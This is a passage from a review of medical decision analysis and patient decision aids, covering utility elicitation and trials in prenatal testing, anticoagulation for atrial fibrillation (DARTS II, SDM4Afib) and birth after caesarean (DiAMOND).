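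In step 4, the program has few ties to check, even though the number of possible strategies grows exponentially with the size of the decision tree. Chajewska and colleagues proved that as one utility varies, the number of strategies that can become best is at most the number of points in the tree.

The quality of the prior depends on the earlier interviews. Chajewska and Koller proposed a detailed version that divides the population into several types of women and allows for random error in recorded answers. It can also include correlations, so that an answer about one outcome involving a child with Down's syndrome changes the estimates for similar outcomes. This should reduce the number of questions each woman has to answer, but learning the correlations takes many interviews.

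### Tests with stored answers

Chajewska and colleagues tested the algorithm on 51 of the utility functions Kuppermann had collected, using a model with 108 outcomes. They divided the functions into five parts, learned the prior from four of them and tested the algorithm on the fifth, repeating this for each part and each age. With so few women, they could not reliably learn correlations, so each answer updated the utility of only one outcome. The ranges in the table show how the averages varied with the mother's age.

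| Result | Looser stopping threshold | Stricter threshold (0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest questions | 2 | 3 |
| Most questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average utility lost | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest utility loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

At the looser threshold, the program lost about as much utility as the 1998 method while asking far fewer questions. At the stricter threshold, it lost substantially less. The program usually overestimated the loss, so on average it erred towards asking too many questions.

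The largest losses are much less reassuring. The 1998 paper used a scale from 0, the woman's own death, to 1, a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy in which she knew throughout that the baby was unaffected. A loss of 0.28 is therefore as bad as adding a 28% risk of death to the best outcome. The threshold limits only the average loss over the program's current distribution, so it can't protect a woman whose preferences the prior treats as very unlikely. A prior learned from about 40 women will probably miss some preferences that are not rare.

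In these tests, the program looked up each answer in the stored utility function instead of asking a patient, so the results provide no evidence about error or fatigue, the two problems that had motivated the method. The stored utilities may also contain errors, because they came from long interviews. If so, the program may have been good at predicting what women had told an interviewer without finding the best strategy for them.

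One result does suggest that women could have answered the questions fairly reliably. On average, the odds in the first question were 41 percentage points away from those at which the woman would be indifferent. The gap was 21 points in the second question and 13 in the third. People are more consistent when a choice isn't close. A pregnant woman might still find it upsetting to consider gambles on her own death.

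### Patients' and doctors' preferences

Such questions would be unnecessary if most women had similar preferences, or if doctors knew what their patients wanted. *Patient or Physician Preferences for Decision Analysis* (Heckerling, Verp and Albert, 1999) compared patients' preferences with those of their physicians. Both groups rated written descriptions of the possible outcomes. The researchers then calculated whether amniocentesis or CVS would be better for each patient, once from her own ratings and once from her physician's.

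Women's choices were clearly associated with the recommendation based on their own ratings. The odds of choosing a test were 4.44 times as high when that recommendation favoured it. For the recommendation based on the physician's ratings, the odds ratio was 1.60 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 3.26), so there may have been no association. The two recommendations agreed little better than chance, with a kappa of 0.085, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

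The low agreement is the stronger reason not to use a doctor's preferences in place of a patient's. The interval for the patients' own ratings, 2.53 to 7.78, overlaps the other interval, which leaves some doubt about how much better those ratings predicted the choice. Women also gave their ratings after they were referred for testing. Some may have already decided and rated the outcomes to match, which would make their ratings look like better predictors than they were. Heckerling and colleagues acknowledged this and called for studies that ask about preferences earlier.

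### A gamble question in the clinic

Since the 1970s, Pauker and Pauker had used decision analysis in prenatal counselling, combining a patient's utilities with the probabilities of the outcomes. But in her thesis, *Decision Making in Prenatal Testing* (1999), the psychologist Hilary Bekker found no published evidence that it led to better decisions. She therefore ran a randomised trial at a hospital in Leeds with women whose triple test had shown a higher chance of Down's syndrome. The triple test is an older blood test that only estimates this chance.

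Bekker gave all the consultations. In half of them, she added a diagram of the options and a gamble question. She asked the woman to imagine a 50% chance that the baby had Down's syndrome and say whether she would continue the pregnancy, then changed the percentage until the woman could not decide. A graph combined that percentage with the woman's triple test result to show whether she should consider a diagnostic test. Bekker stressed that the decision was still the woman's own.

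In the notation used earlier, a woman who is undecided at a probability p has t = p × d. If she minds a miscarriage as much as a termination, and the test again causes 5 miscarriages per 1,000 pregnancies, testing is worthwhile when her risk exceeds 0.005 × p/(1 − p). This threshold is 5 in 1,000 if p is 50%, and 20 in 1,000 if p is 80%. A single gamble can therefore be enough to advise her, but only if we assume she finds miscarriage and termination equally bad.

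*Applying decision analysis to facilitate informed decision making about prenatal diagnosis* (Bekker, Hewison and Thornton, 2004) compared decision analysis with ordinary consultations among 117 women. Decision analysis didn't change how many women had a diagnostic test (48 of 59, against 47 of 58 after an ordinary consultation). It did give women a more realistic view of their risk and, over time, reduced their decisional conflict, a questionnaire measure of how unsure and uninformed a patient feels about a choice. Knowledge and anxiety did not differ between the groups. Consultations with decision analysis took six minutes longer (about 32 minutes rather than 26, according to the thesis).

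Bekker and colleagues also concluded from recordings of what women said that decision analysis led to more informed decisions. In the thesis, which analysed 106 of the women, Bekker counted how many of five topics each woman gave reasons for and against: having a test, not having one, Down's syndrome, miscarriage and termination. Women in the decision analysis group gave favourable reasons for an average of 2.6 topics, compared with 2.1 in the other group, and unfavourable reasons for 2.4, compared with 1.9.

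Part of that difference may come from the gamble question, which requires a woman to talk about termination. In the decision analysis group, 76% made a neutral or positive comment about termination, compared with 39% of the others. Bekker also points out that the trial can't separate the effects of the diagram, the gamble and the advice. If the diagram alone helped women consider both options, a clinic could get the benefit without asking for utilities.

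The gamble may have had a drawback. Immediately after the consultation, women who had faced it rated the information slightly less useful than women who had not (4.9 versus 5.4 out of 6), although the 2004 paper reports no overall difference in usefulness. Women who faced the gamble also used fewer positive words during the consultation. Bekker suggests that decision analysis may have confronted women with difficult issues, or given them a better chance to express how they felt.

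A questionnaire after the consultation asked women to rate five outcomes, such as a healthy baby or a miscarriage, on separate scales. Of these women, 55% did not put all five in a strict order, and decision analysis made no clear difference to this. Expected utility theory allows ties between outcomes, although Bekker treats the lack of a strict order as a failure to meet the theory's requirements. Women who tried an earlier version of the questionnaire had said that some of the outcomes were equally good or bad. If a program forced a woman to choose between two such outcomes, her answer would give little information about her preferences.

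### Computerised decision aids

Kuppermann, whose interviews had supplied the data for the adaptive algorithm, took a different approach in her own program, a decision aid that helped patients choose between medical options. It showed each woman her personal risk, for example as 4 yellow balls among 1,000. Each woman rated aspects of testing from "absolutely critical" to "not at all important" in a values clarification exercise, which helps patients see what matters to them. The program suggested strategies that might suit her, but didn't recommend one outright.

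In *Computerized Prenatal Genetic Testing Decision-Assisting Tool* (2009), Kuppermann, Norton and colleagues compared the program with California's official booklet in a randomised trial of 496 women. Women who used the program scored 79.5% on a knowledge test, against 64.9% for the booklet group. According to *Tool helps women decide if prenatal genetic testing is the right decision*, a summary by the US health agency AHRQ, 64% of the program group correctly estimated their chance of carrying a fetus with Down's syndrome, against 15% of the booklet group. This gap is unsurprising because the booklet didn't give women their individual risk.

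The effect on women's choices is harder to interpret. *The Effect of a Decision-Assisting Tool on Prenatal Testing Inclinations and Behaviors* (Kuppermann, Gregorich and Nease, 2004) reported how many women aged 35 and over had amniocentesis or CVS, grouped by their initial inclination to have amniocentesis.

| Group | Low or moderate inclination | High inclination | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
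| Booklet | 29.2% | 94.9% | 66.4% |
| Program | 44.8% | 84.3% | 66.3% |

The program evidently changed minds in both directions. Kuppermann and colleagues conclude that it is unbiased and helps women make informed choices. The unchanged total supports the first conclusion, but a confusing program could also weaken the link between what women wanted at first and what they did later. To show that the new choices were better, the researchers would have had to compare them with an independent measure of each woman's values, as Heckerling and colleagues did by calculating a recommendation from each woman's ratings.

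In a later trial, *Effect of Enhanced Information, Values Clarification, and Removal of Financial Barriers*, Kuppermann, Pena and colleagues (2014) gave 710 women either usual care or a decision guide with free testing, to measure the effect on their use of prenatal tests. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 5.9% of the women with the guide had amniocentesis or CVS, compared with 12.3% under usual care, and that 25.6% had no testing, compared with 20.4%. Free tests should, if anything, have increased use, so the guide was probably responsible for the decrease. Kuppermann took the result as a sign that some women had been having tests without being clear about the implications.

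The guide took an hour to use, which may be too long for a busy clinic. In 2004, Kuppermann expected her first program to be ready for clinical use in 2006. After the 2014 trial, her team was still developing a version for clinics, according to Vicki Contie of the US National Institutes of Health.

There is no sign that the adaptive algorithm was ever used with patients, in a clinic or a trial. It had more influence on computer scientists. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, for example, describes it as the main exception in a field that had hardly studied how to weigh the effort of questioning against the benefit of better decisions. It is unclear why clinics didn't adopt it, but one practical obstacle is that a new test creates new outcomes, so researchers would have to interview another group of women before the program had a suitable prior.

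### Newer blood tests

Non-invasive prenatal testing has since made the original trade-off much less important. It examines fragments of DNA from the pregnancy in a sample of the mother's blood. It can't cause a miscarriage, and it is much more accurate than the triple test. It is still a screening test, so a woman with a positive result needs amniocentesis or CVS to confirm it.

Suppose the blood test detects 99% of fetuses with Down's syndrome and wrongly gives a positive result for 0.1% of the others. Among 1,000 women aged 36 with a risk of 4 in 1,000, about five will test positive, four of them correctly. If only the women who test positive have an invasive test, and the invasive test causes a miscarriage in 5 of every 1,000 pregnancies, it will cause about one miscarriage for every 40,000 women screened. Giving all 40,000 an invasive test would cause 200. A woman's attitude to miscarriage,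 which the old programs measured carefully, therefore has little effect on whether she should start with the blood test.

Her other preferences still matter. Some women don't want to know, and a positive result leads to a decision about an invasive test and perhaps about ending the pregnancy. In *Does an educational video for aneuploidy screening improve informed choice*, Lim, Lewis and colleagues (2022) note that hospitals increasingly offer the blood test as the first screening test, which makes good counselling beforehand particularly important. They tested a 16-minute video in a randomised trial and counted a choice as informed if the woman had good knowledge and acted in line with her values.

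*Informed choice of pregnant women regarding noninvasive prenatal testing in Korea* (Choi, 2022) used a similar measure in a survey of 129 women from an online community. Of the 91 who had a clear attitude towards the test, 63 made an informed choice and 28 did not. The most common reason was lack of knowledge, which affected 21 of the 28, while 11 had acted against their own stated attitude. A general attitude towards a test is a much cruder measure than a utility function, so the survey may have missed subtler mismatches.

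Decision aids for prenatal screening mostly address women's lack of knowledge. *Use of Decision Support Tools to Empower Pregnant Women*, a systematic review, found ten studies of such aids, nine of them on digital aids. Women who used one generally knew more and had less decisional conflict than those who received standard care, though two studies found no effect on knowledge.

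## Blood thinners for atrial fibrillation

Bekker's gamble question added only six minutes to a prenatal consultation in Leeds. In the early 2000s, researchers at Newcastle University tried a much fuller form of decision analysis with older patients who had atrial fibrillation, a condition in which the heart beats irregularly and clots can form inside it. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke fivefold, according to *Systematic Review of Patient Decision Aids for Stroke Prevention Therapy* (Baers, Adekanye and colleagues, 2022). Anticoagulants, or blood thinners, cut that risk by about 65% but increase the risk of major bleeding. The standard anticoagulant in the early 2000s was warfarin, which requires regular blood tests, and the usual alternative was aspirin.

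The 109 patients who completed the Newcastle trial had an average stroke risk of 2.16% a year, according to Baers and colleagues. Suppose that is a patient's risk without treatment, so that warfarin would prevent about 14 strokes a year among 1,000 such patients, and suppose it would cause 10 extra major bleeds. Suppose also that a stroke costs the patient the equivalent of five years of good health and a bleed costs one. If a year on warfarin with neither event has utility u, and a year without warfarin has utility 1, warfarin is better than no treatment when, approximately,

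1 − u < 0.014 × 5 − 0.010 × 1 = 0.06.

The patient should therefore take warfarin if u is above 0.94. Someone who would give up more than about three weeks of good health a year to avoid the tablets and blood tests should decline. For a patient with a stroke risk of 6% a year, the threshold falls to about 0.8, and few people would mind warfarin that much. Preferences matter most for patients at modest risk, like those in the trial. Aspirin also prevents some strokes, so the threshold for choosing warfarin over aspirin would probably be higher.

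### Three kinds of consultation

The trial, known as DARTS II, enrolled patients over 60 who had never had a stroke. According to its entry in a public register of trials, ISRCTN's *Decision Analysis in Routine Treatment II* (2002), it aimed to test whether computer programs could reduce decisional conflict "under ideal circumstances". If they could, a larger trial in ordinary practice would follow.

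The researchers randomly assigned patients to one of three kinds of consultation. In the first, a GP followed paper guidelines and told the patient which treatment was recommended. In the second, the GP used a short program that showed the patient's own risks and benefits, and they then discussed the choice. The third used a longer program in which the patient also answered standard gamble questions about life on treatment and the possible results of treating or not treating. The program used the answers in a Markov model, which follows an imaginary patient between states of health over time and adds up the utility, and then showed the patient which treatment came out better. The paper guidelines came from the same kind of decision analysis, but without the individual patient's values.

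Kaner, Heaven and colleagues (2007), in *Medical communication and technology*, filmed 29 of the first 31 consultations.

| Consultation | Number filmed | Median length | Middle half of consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper guidelines | 10 | 21 minutes | 19–26 minutes |
| Shorter program | 11 | 31 minutes | 16–41 minutes |
| Longer program with gambles | 8 | 44 minutes | 39–55 minutes |

A GP consultation in Britain usually lasted about ten minutes, so even consultations using the paper guidelines took twice as long as normal. In the eight consultations with gambles, the gambles took between 28% and 51% of the time, most often about 35%. That is roughly a quarter of an hour in a typical consultation, enough to account for the whole difference in time between the two programs. The GPs did not get faster with practice.

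Patients did not talk more when they had a program to help them. In the ten minutes before the decision, the GP made 60% of the remarks with the paper guidelines, 65% with the shorter program and 64% with the longer one. These differences were not statistically significant. Kaner and colleagues concluded that the programs helped GPs to convey information but found no clear evidence that they led to more sharing of the decision. The comparison has a serious weakness. A different GP gave each kind of consultation, so any difference between them could be due to how each GP talked to patients.

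### Why the gambles stopped

The researchers abandoned the longer program in October 2003, after eight consultations, because of what they learned from planned observations of some consultations and interviews with the patients afterwards. Murtagh, Thomson and colleagues (2007), in *Qualitative methods in a randomised controlled trial*, report that the standard gamble was confusing people and was unlikely to produce valid data on what they valued. Kaner and colleagues add that a number of patients found the exercise hard to understand and were uncomfortable doing it. These problems arose even though the team had piloted the program and trained the GP to use it.

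The patients were therefore struggling with the form of the question as well as with settling on an exact answer. They had come to talk about tablets, and 24 of the 29 filmed patients were already taking warfarin. The program asked them to set that aside, imagine living in some other state of health and say what risk they would run to escape it. A patient could easily have taken this as a question about the real risk of warfarin, or as an offer of a dangerous treatment. In *Doctor-patient interaction in a randomised controlled trial of decision-support tools*, Rapley, May and colleagues (2006) analysed the conversations and described patients who alternated between listening passively and being required to make their experience "calculable".

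Stopping was sensible. If a patient misunderstands a gamble, the Markov model still produces a recommendation, and neither the patient nor the GP can tell that it rests on a mistake. The recommendation also looks more personal than the paper guidelines, so it could do more harm than no recommendation.

### Four patients in sixteen

The trial continued with the paper guidelines and the shorter program. In *A patient decision aid to support shared decision-making on anti-thrombotic treatment*, Thomson, Eccles and colleagues report that patients who used the program had slightly less decisional conflict straight after the consultation. The mean difference was 0.18 points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.34), equivalent to about 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Kaner and colleagues describe the effect as transient.

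The effect on treatment was much larger. Among patients who were not already taking warfarin, 4 of 16 started it after using the program, compared with 15 of 16 in the guidelines group.

If the kind of consultation made no difference, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about once in 6,000 trials. The small number of patients therefore can't explain it alone, but it does make the size of the effect uncertain. Patients who used the program were 0.27 times as likely to start warfarin, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.63. These figures assume that the patients were independent, but everyone in a group had seen the same GP. A difference in how persuasive the two GPs were could have produced the same result without the program.

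Even with identical GPs, the trial would not have isolated the program's effect, because the guidelines group received direct advice while the other group received information and an invitation to decide. The result of fifteen out of sixteen may mostly reflect older patients' tendency to do what a doctor recommends.

The program may have helped people act on their preferences, or it may have put them off a good treatment. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar preferences and stroke risks, so the right proportion of patients starting warfarin should have been about the same in both. The actual proportions differed by 69 percentage points, so patients in at least one group must have made many decisions that did not match their values. If half the patients in each group would have wanted warfarin after full reflection, a quarter of the program group went without a drug they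 wanted, and 44% of the guidelines group started one they didn't want.

Thomson and colleagues were worried that the program reduced the use of an effective treatment, which could affect patients' health. With the program, 11 fewer patients started warfarin. On the figures used earlier, those 11 would together have one extra stroke about every six or seven years, and one fewer major bleed about every nine years. At this level of risk, refusing warfarin is a reasonable choice for someone who strongly dislikes it. It would be surprising if twelve out of sixteen patients disliked it that much, but nobody measured whether they did, since the gambles intended for this were abandoned.

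Kaner and colleagues, writing before the trial's results were published, say that treatment decisions did not differ between the groups. This doesn't fit the figures for the 32 patients who were not already taking warfarin when they joined the trial. Kaner and colleagues may have meant all 109 patients, 71% of whom were already taking it.

### A bad program or a bad question?

Some of the trouble probably came from the program. Members of the British panel that valued health states online had a three-hour training session first, whereas the DARTS II patients, whose median age was 72, had to learn the method and answer the questions in about fifteen minutes, in front of a doctor they had never met. Some told interviewers that they saw themselves as research subjects rather than real patients, which would not have encouraged them to persist with a difficult exercise.

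Bekker's gamble went better and was less demanding, since the women were already thinking about its subject and had to give only one number. An adaptive program like that of Chajewska and colleagues could also have saved time in Newcastle, because patients at high risk of a stroke could have skipped the gambles.

But fewer and clearer questions would not solve a problem that also affects people who understand the method. In *The Effect of Search Procedures on Utility Elicitations*, Lenert, Cher and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned paid, healthy volunteers to one of two computer programs. Both programs described health states related to Gaucher's disease, a rare inherited illness, and then measured how the volunteers valued them. The programs differed only in how they searched for the point of indifference. One moved in steps (titration), and the other alternated between high and low values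 ("ping-pong").

The search procedure strongly influenced the results. Together with the scaling method, it shifted the average utility of the same health state by as much as 0.28. The differences remained when the questions were repeated two and three weeks later. Lenert and colleagues found no sign that people were converging on a single true value, and suggested that elicitation may create the utilities it is supposed to measure.

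Suppose, for example, that a patient has no exact figure in mind for life on warfarin. She would clearly take a gamble with a 98% chance of life without it, would clearly refuse one with an 89% chance, and finds everything in between hard to judge. If the program starts at 100% and works down, she may keep accepting the gamble until she first feels doubtful, at 97%. If it starts low and works up, she may keep refusing until she first feels tempted, at 90%. The program would record a utility of 0.97 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. With the threshold at 0.94, she would be advised to take warfarin only in the first case.

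Asking again reduces random noise in the answers, but the patient could give the same answer every week and it would still depend on the program. So a high rate of repeated answers, like those reported for money gambles and film ratings, cannot show that a question measures what it is meant to.

Lenert and colleagues studied healthy people who were paid to imagine an unfamiliar disease. Patients who have taken warfarin for years should have firmer views about it, so the order of the questions may influence them less. The 0.28 difference is also the largest one and combines two influences, but it is more than four times the distance between perfect health and the threshold of 0.94. Even a quarter of it would be enough to reverse the advice for many patients at modest risk.

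The health economist Brazier found similar evidence when comparing two variants of the standard gamble, which should give the same values if people are reporting preferences they already hold. The values differed significantly, and changing the order of the variants also changed the results significantly. When the interviewers asked people for their reasons, the replies suggested that the method itself had influenced them.

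A different format removes one known source of bias. People tend to give extra weight to a certain outcome, such as the one in every standard gamble. *Lottery Equivalents*, a note on utility assessment, proposes comparing two gambles instead. For example, the patient might choose between a 50% chance of life on warfarin and a chance p of life without it, with death as the other possible outcome in both. When she is indifferent,

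0.5 × u = p, so u = 2p.

A patient who is indifferent at p = 47% has a utility of 0.94. Neither option is certain, so certainty can't distort the comparison. However, an error of two percentage points in p becomes an error of 0.04 in u, and the patient has to keep two sets of odds in mind instead of one. The method would therefore be little improvement for patients who were already confused by the ordinary gamble.

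The same difficulty arises without gambles. The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire describes a person's health in five areas, such as pain and mobility, with five levels in each. To attach utilities to its 3,125 possible combinations, researchers interviewed about a thousand members of the public in England. They asked people to compare pairs of health states and to say how many years of life they would give up to spend the rest in full health. The researchers published the values in 2018. The answers came from volunteers with time to spare, questioned by trained interviewers, but an official review still criticised their quality, as well as the statistical model. The researchers defended both. In 2019 NICE, which decides which treatments the English health service should pay for, recommended against using the values. Another team later set out to run a new survey of the public across the whole United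 Kingdom.

The confusion in Newcastle may well have been the program's fault, and a shorter, better explained set of gambles might have avoided it. The lack of precision, however, seems to come from the standard gamble itself. It can probably identify a patient who hates warfarin or one who hardly notices it, but it is much less suited to telling whether someone is just above or just below 0.94, where precision would matter most to the decision.

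### Programs that leave out the gambles

Some developers continued to offer doctors software that weighs risks against benefits. One of them, Eckman, says in *Computer Assist in Prescribing Stroke Preventing Therapy* that his computer model was at first separate from patients' electronic records and that only a small group of doctors used it. His team then decided to build it into the records system, since it "won't do anything" if people don't use it.

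Most later programs for atrial fibrillation resemble the shorter DARTS II program more than the longer one. They show patients their risks, compare the drugs, and leave patients' priorities to come out in conversation. Patients can now also choose newer anticoagulants, which don't need the regular blood tests that warfarin requires. This has weakened one of the main reasons for refusing treatment, although some patients worry about the cost.

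*Assessment of Shared Decision-making for Stroke Prevention in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Kunneman, Branda and colleagues, 2020) reports the SDM4Afib trial, the largest test that year of such a program in ordinary consultations. The trial included 922 patients at American hospitals and clinics. The program draws 100 small figures and colours in those who would have a stroke within one or five years, with and without treatment. It then compares the drugs on practical matters such as blood tests, cost, diet and whether doctors can reverse the effect in an emergency. It doesn't elicit utilities or recommend a drug.

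The program improved several measures of how well clinicians involved their patients, and clinicians were more satisfied with the conversation. It did not lengthen the visit or change how many patients had anticoagulant treatment. Decisional conflict was 16.6 out of 100 with the program and 17.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients in both groups already had little conflict, which left little room for improvement.

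The pictures also did little to help patients remember their risk. Only 6.7% of those who had used the program could state their own risk of a stroke to within 10% of the correct figure, compared with 5.1% of the others. With a margin of 30%, the figures were 11.0% and 9.2%. Such poor recall makes it less surprising that the Newcastle patients found it hard to trade one imaginary risk against another.

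Kunneman and colleagues avoided the main flaw of DARTS II by assigning each visit at random, so the same clinician could see some patients with the program and others without it. But a clinician who has learned to explain risks with the program may go on doing so without it. About four in five of the patients were already taking an anticoagulant or had recently taken one. The other 197 were new to the treatment, six times as many as in DARTS II, and the program's effects on shared decision-making were not detectably different for them than for the rest.

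*Effectiveness of shared decision making strategies for stroke prevention* (Ozanne, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) tested one program for patients to use before the visit and another for patients and clinicians to use together. The study included 1,117 patients at six American medical centres. Patients who had both programs knew more than those who had neither, and their decisional conflict was 6.3 points lower on the 100-point scale. Treatment choices again did not differ in any important way, and the visits were not detectably longer.

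Neither large trial found anything like the fall in warfarin use in DARTS II. This makes it more likely that the fall had to do with the two GPs, or with the difference between giving advice and inviting a choice, than with showing patients their risks. The comparison isn't exact, because the newer drugs are easier to live with and many of the American patients were at higher risk. The eight trials and smaller studies that Baers and colleagues reviewed, which include DARTS II and SDM4Afib, found inconsistent effects on whether patients started an anticoagulant.

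These programs still vary in how long they take. CardioSmart, a website for heart patients, describes an aid that can take 15 to 20 minutes to complete, about as long as the gambles alone took in Newcastle. SDM4Afib suggests that clinicians can fit a program into a normal visit if they are free to use only the parts they need.

### A slider in place of a gamble

One recent program does ask patients about their values, but with a much simpler question that doesn't require them to imagine a gamble. *A Web-Based Tool to Perform a Values Clarification for Stroke Prevention* (Dorsch, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) describes a slider that people could move between avoiding a stroke and avoiding a bleed. Moving it towards avoiding a stroke shifted a pointer towards "start anticoagulation", and moving it the other way shifted the pointer towards "don't start anticoagulation".

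Dorsch and colleagues tested the program in an online survey of 673 Americans aged 45 to 64 who did not have atrial fibrillation. They asked everyone to imagine being newly diagnosed with it and having a borderline risk of stroke, where guidelines don't clearly recommend for or against treatment. One group read a text, another also saw a picture of the risk, and a third got both plus the slider.

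| Result | Text only | Text and picture | Text, picture and slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt sure, informed, clear and supported | 61.2% | 66.5% | 67.0% |
| Clear about which benefits and risks mattered most | 88.2% | 84.9% | 86.5% |
| Likelihood of taking the drug (0–100) | 58.3 | 51.4 | 51.9 |
| Perceived reduction in stroke risk (0–100) | 63.8 | 54.2 | 58.6 |

The slider made almost no difference. People who used it were no more confident in their decision than people who saw only the picture, and no clearer about what mattered to them, which is what a values clarification exercise should improve. Most people in all three groups said they were already clear, so the survey could not have detected a large gain. Dorsch and colleagues suspect that the horizontal bar confused people, and that people of this age may need someone to explain the exercise.

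The question "How much more do you care about strokes than bleeds?" also has no unit, and better design would not fix that. Two people with the same preferences could put the slider in different places. The right advice also depends on how likely the drug is to prevent a stroke or cause a bleed. In the earlier example, warfarin prevents 14 strokes for every 10 bleeds it causes, so someone who thinks the two are equally bad should lean towards taking it, unless the tablets and blood tests bother them. If the drug prevented only 5 strokes for every 10 bleeds, the same person should decline it. A standard gamble is harder to answer, but its answer can be used directly to weigh the strokes prevented against the bleeds caused.

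Seeing a picture made people expect the drug to reduce their risk by less and made them less inclined to take it. This gives some support to a more favorable interpretation of DARTS II, that patients declined warfarin partly because they had seen how small their risk was. But the effect was about 7 points on a 100-point scale of intentions, much smaller than the difference in DARTS II between 4 and 15 patients out of 16.

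The type of picture mattered about as much as having one at all. People who saw a risk score on a gauge rated their likelihood of taking the drug at 48.8, while those who saw rows of small figures showing how many would have a stroke rated it at 55.4. Dropping the gambles had spared people a confusing question, but the designer's choice of display could still influence their decision, much as the search procedure had influenced the volunteers' utilities in 1998.

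## Birth after a caesarean

Patients in Newcastle could not manage standard gambles, but there are easier ways to ask about utilities. In the DiAMOND trial (south-west England and Scotland, 2004 to 2006), about 250 pregnant women rated possible outcomes on a laptop, and a program used the ratings to recommend how each woman should give birth.

All 742 women in the trial had had one caesarean. A woman in this position can usually choose between a planned caesarean and trying for a vaginal birth. An attempt at vaginal birth may end in an emergency caesarean, and in rare cases the scar on the womb tears during labour. A planned caesarean avoids most of that risk but is a major operation with its own complications. Often neither option is clearly safer, so the decision depends on which outcomes the woman most wants to avoid.

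*The DiAMOND trial protocol* (Montgomery, 2004) describes the three groups to which the researchers randomly assigned the women. One group had only the usual care from midwives and obstetricians. The second also used an information program that described the outcomes for mother and baby and showed the probability of each in numbers and pictures. These women could return to the program later on a website. According to the trial's ISRCTN entry, the program did not explicitly ask for their preferences or recommend an option.

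The third group used a decision analysis program, usually at home or at work, with a researcher there to help. Each woman read descriptions of the outcomes without their probabilities, then gave every outcome a value from 0 to 1 by marking a line, known as a visual analogue scale. The program put her ratings into a decision tree that she couldn't see, combined them with the probabilities, and printed the option with the higher expected utility. At 35 weeks, the researchers wrote to the women in both program groups, encouraging them to discuss the results at their next clinic visit.

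### Ratings in place of gambles

Rating is easier than a standard gamble because a woman considers one outcome at a time and doesn't have to think about odds. In the Korean survey on liver disease, fewer people gave inconsistent answers on a rating scale than in standard gambles. In *Decision-making about mode of delivery after previous caesarean section*, Emmett, Murphy and colleagues (2007) piloted both programs with 15 women who had recently given birth and 11 who were pregnant. The women found the rating exercise acceptable, but some still had difficulty completing it, so the team added a training session.

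But a rating doesn't measure how much risk a person would accept. Suppose a woman who tries for a vaginal birth has an extra 2 in 1,000 chance of losing the baby. If she doesn't lose the baby, she has a 70% chance of a vaginal birth and a 30% chance of an emergency caesarean. The table shows two sets of invented answers that the same woman might give.

| | Ratings | Standard gambles |
|---|---|---|
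| Vaginal birth | 1 | 1 |
| Planned caesarean | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| Emergency caesarean | 0.60 | 0.998 |
| Losing the baby | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of trying for a vaginal birth | 0.878 | 0.9974 |
| Expected utility of a planned caesarean | 0.800 | 0.9990 |

Both sets rank the outcomes the same way, but the ratings favour trying for a vaginal birth and the gambles favour a planned caesarean. If the 0.80 rating were a true utility, she would accept a 20% risk of losing the baby to avoid a planned caesarean, which hardly anyone would. She probably meant only that a caesarean was somewhat worse than a vaginal birth. A program that treats ratings as utilities therefore gives common, mild drawbacks too much weight compared with rare disasters, which in this example favours vaginal birth. The effect on DiAMOND's recommendations would depend on the women's ratings and the probabilities in the tree.

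A gamble can also be much closer to the actual decision than those used in Newcastle. In *Mode of delivery preferences in a diverse population of pregnant women*, researchers asked 240 women how high the chance of an attempted vaginal birth ending in a caesarean would have to be before they would choose a planned caesarean instead. About 91% said they preferred a vaginal birth, and on average these women would accept a 59% to 75% chance of a caesarean, depending on the circumstances described. A clinician could compare a woman's answer directly with her chance of an emergency caesarean. The question leaves out the rarer risks, but it doesn't need a scale from death to perfect health.

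### Information against elicitation

Both programs reduced decisional conflict. *Two decision aids for mode of delivery among women with previous caesarean* (Montgomery, Emmett and colleagues, 2007) reports that scores on the 100-point scale were 6.2 points lower with the information program than with usual care (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 8.7) and 4.0 points lower with decision analysis (1.5 to 6.5). The protocol defined a difference of 5.25 to 7.5 points as large enough to matter, and only the information program's reduction reached that range.

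The 2.2-point gap between the two programs could easily be due to chance. With three groups of similar size, its confidence interval would run from roughly 0.3 points in favour of decision analysis to 4.7 in favour of information. Still, there is no sign that rating the outcomes and getting a recommendation made women feel surer than information alone did.

However, decisional conflict may not be a fair test of elicitation. A woman who had always assumed she would have another caesarean may feel less certain when a program recommends the opposite, even if it has helped her notice something important. The University of Bristol's *Reducing caesarean rates* reports that satisfaction was higher with decision analysis, and that women in both program groups knew more and were less anxious than those who had usual care.

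The birth figures weakly favour decision analysis. In that group, 37% of women had a vaginal birth, compared with 30% under usual care and 29% with the information program. The adjusted odds ratio relative to usual care was 1.42, with a confidence interval from 0.94 to 2.14. If the rate under usual care is 30%, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 29% to 48% with decision analysis. The university's announcement said the decision analysis program could prevent 4,000 caesareans a year in England and Wales, but the trial's results were also compatible with no effect.

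Montgomery and colleagues had tried not to favour either kind of birth, and they found the result intriguing. Their interviews suggested that thinking explicitly about values had challenged women's ideas about the best decision and might have strengthened their resolve to have a vaginal birth. Another possible explanation is that the program recommended vaginal birth to many women, perhaps partly because of the rating scale, as in the example above. If the first explanation is right, the women learned something about their own preferences, but if the second is, some of them may have followed a recommendation based on a faulty measurement.

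Comparing the two programs can't settle this, because they differed in more than elicitation. The women in the decision analysis group rated outcomes and received a recommendation, but their program didn't show them the probabilities or give them a website to revisit. A woman who doubted the recommendation couldn't see which risk had decided it. To isolate the value of elicitation, the researchers would have needed a fourth group that saw the probabilities, rated the outcomes and then received a recommendation.

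### Between the recommendation and the birth

The number of vaginal births doesn't show how often women followed the recommendation. A woman may try for a vaginal birth, as the program advised, and end up with an emergency caesarean. Another may have preferred a vaginal birth before she saw the program.

Many women's preferences also changed during pregnancy. *Preferences for mode of delivery after previous caesarean section* (2011) followed the women in the trial and found that only 57% had the same preference at 37 weeks as at 19 weeks. Some of the others had presumably been undecided at first. In the end, 65% of the women had the kind of birth they preferred.

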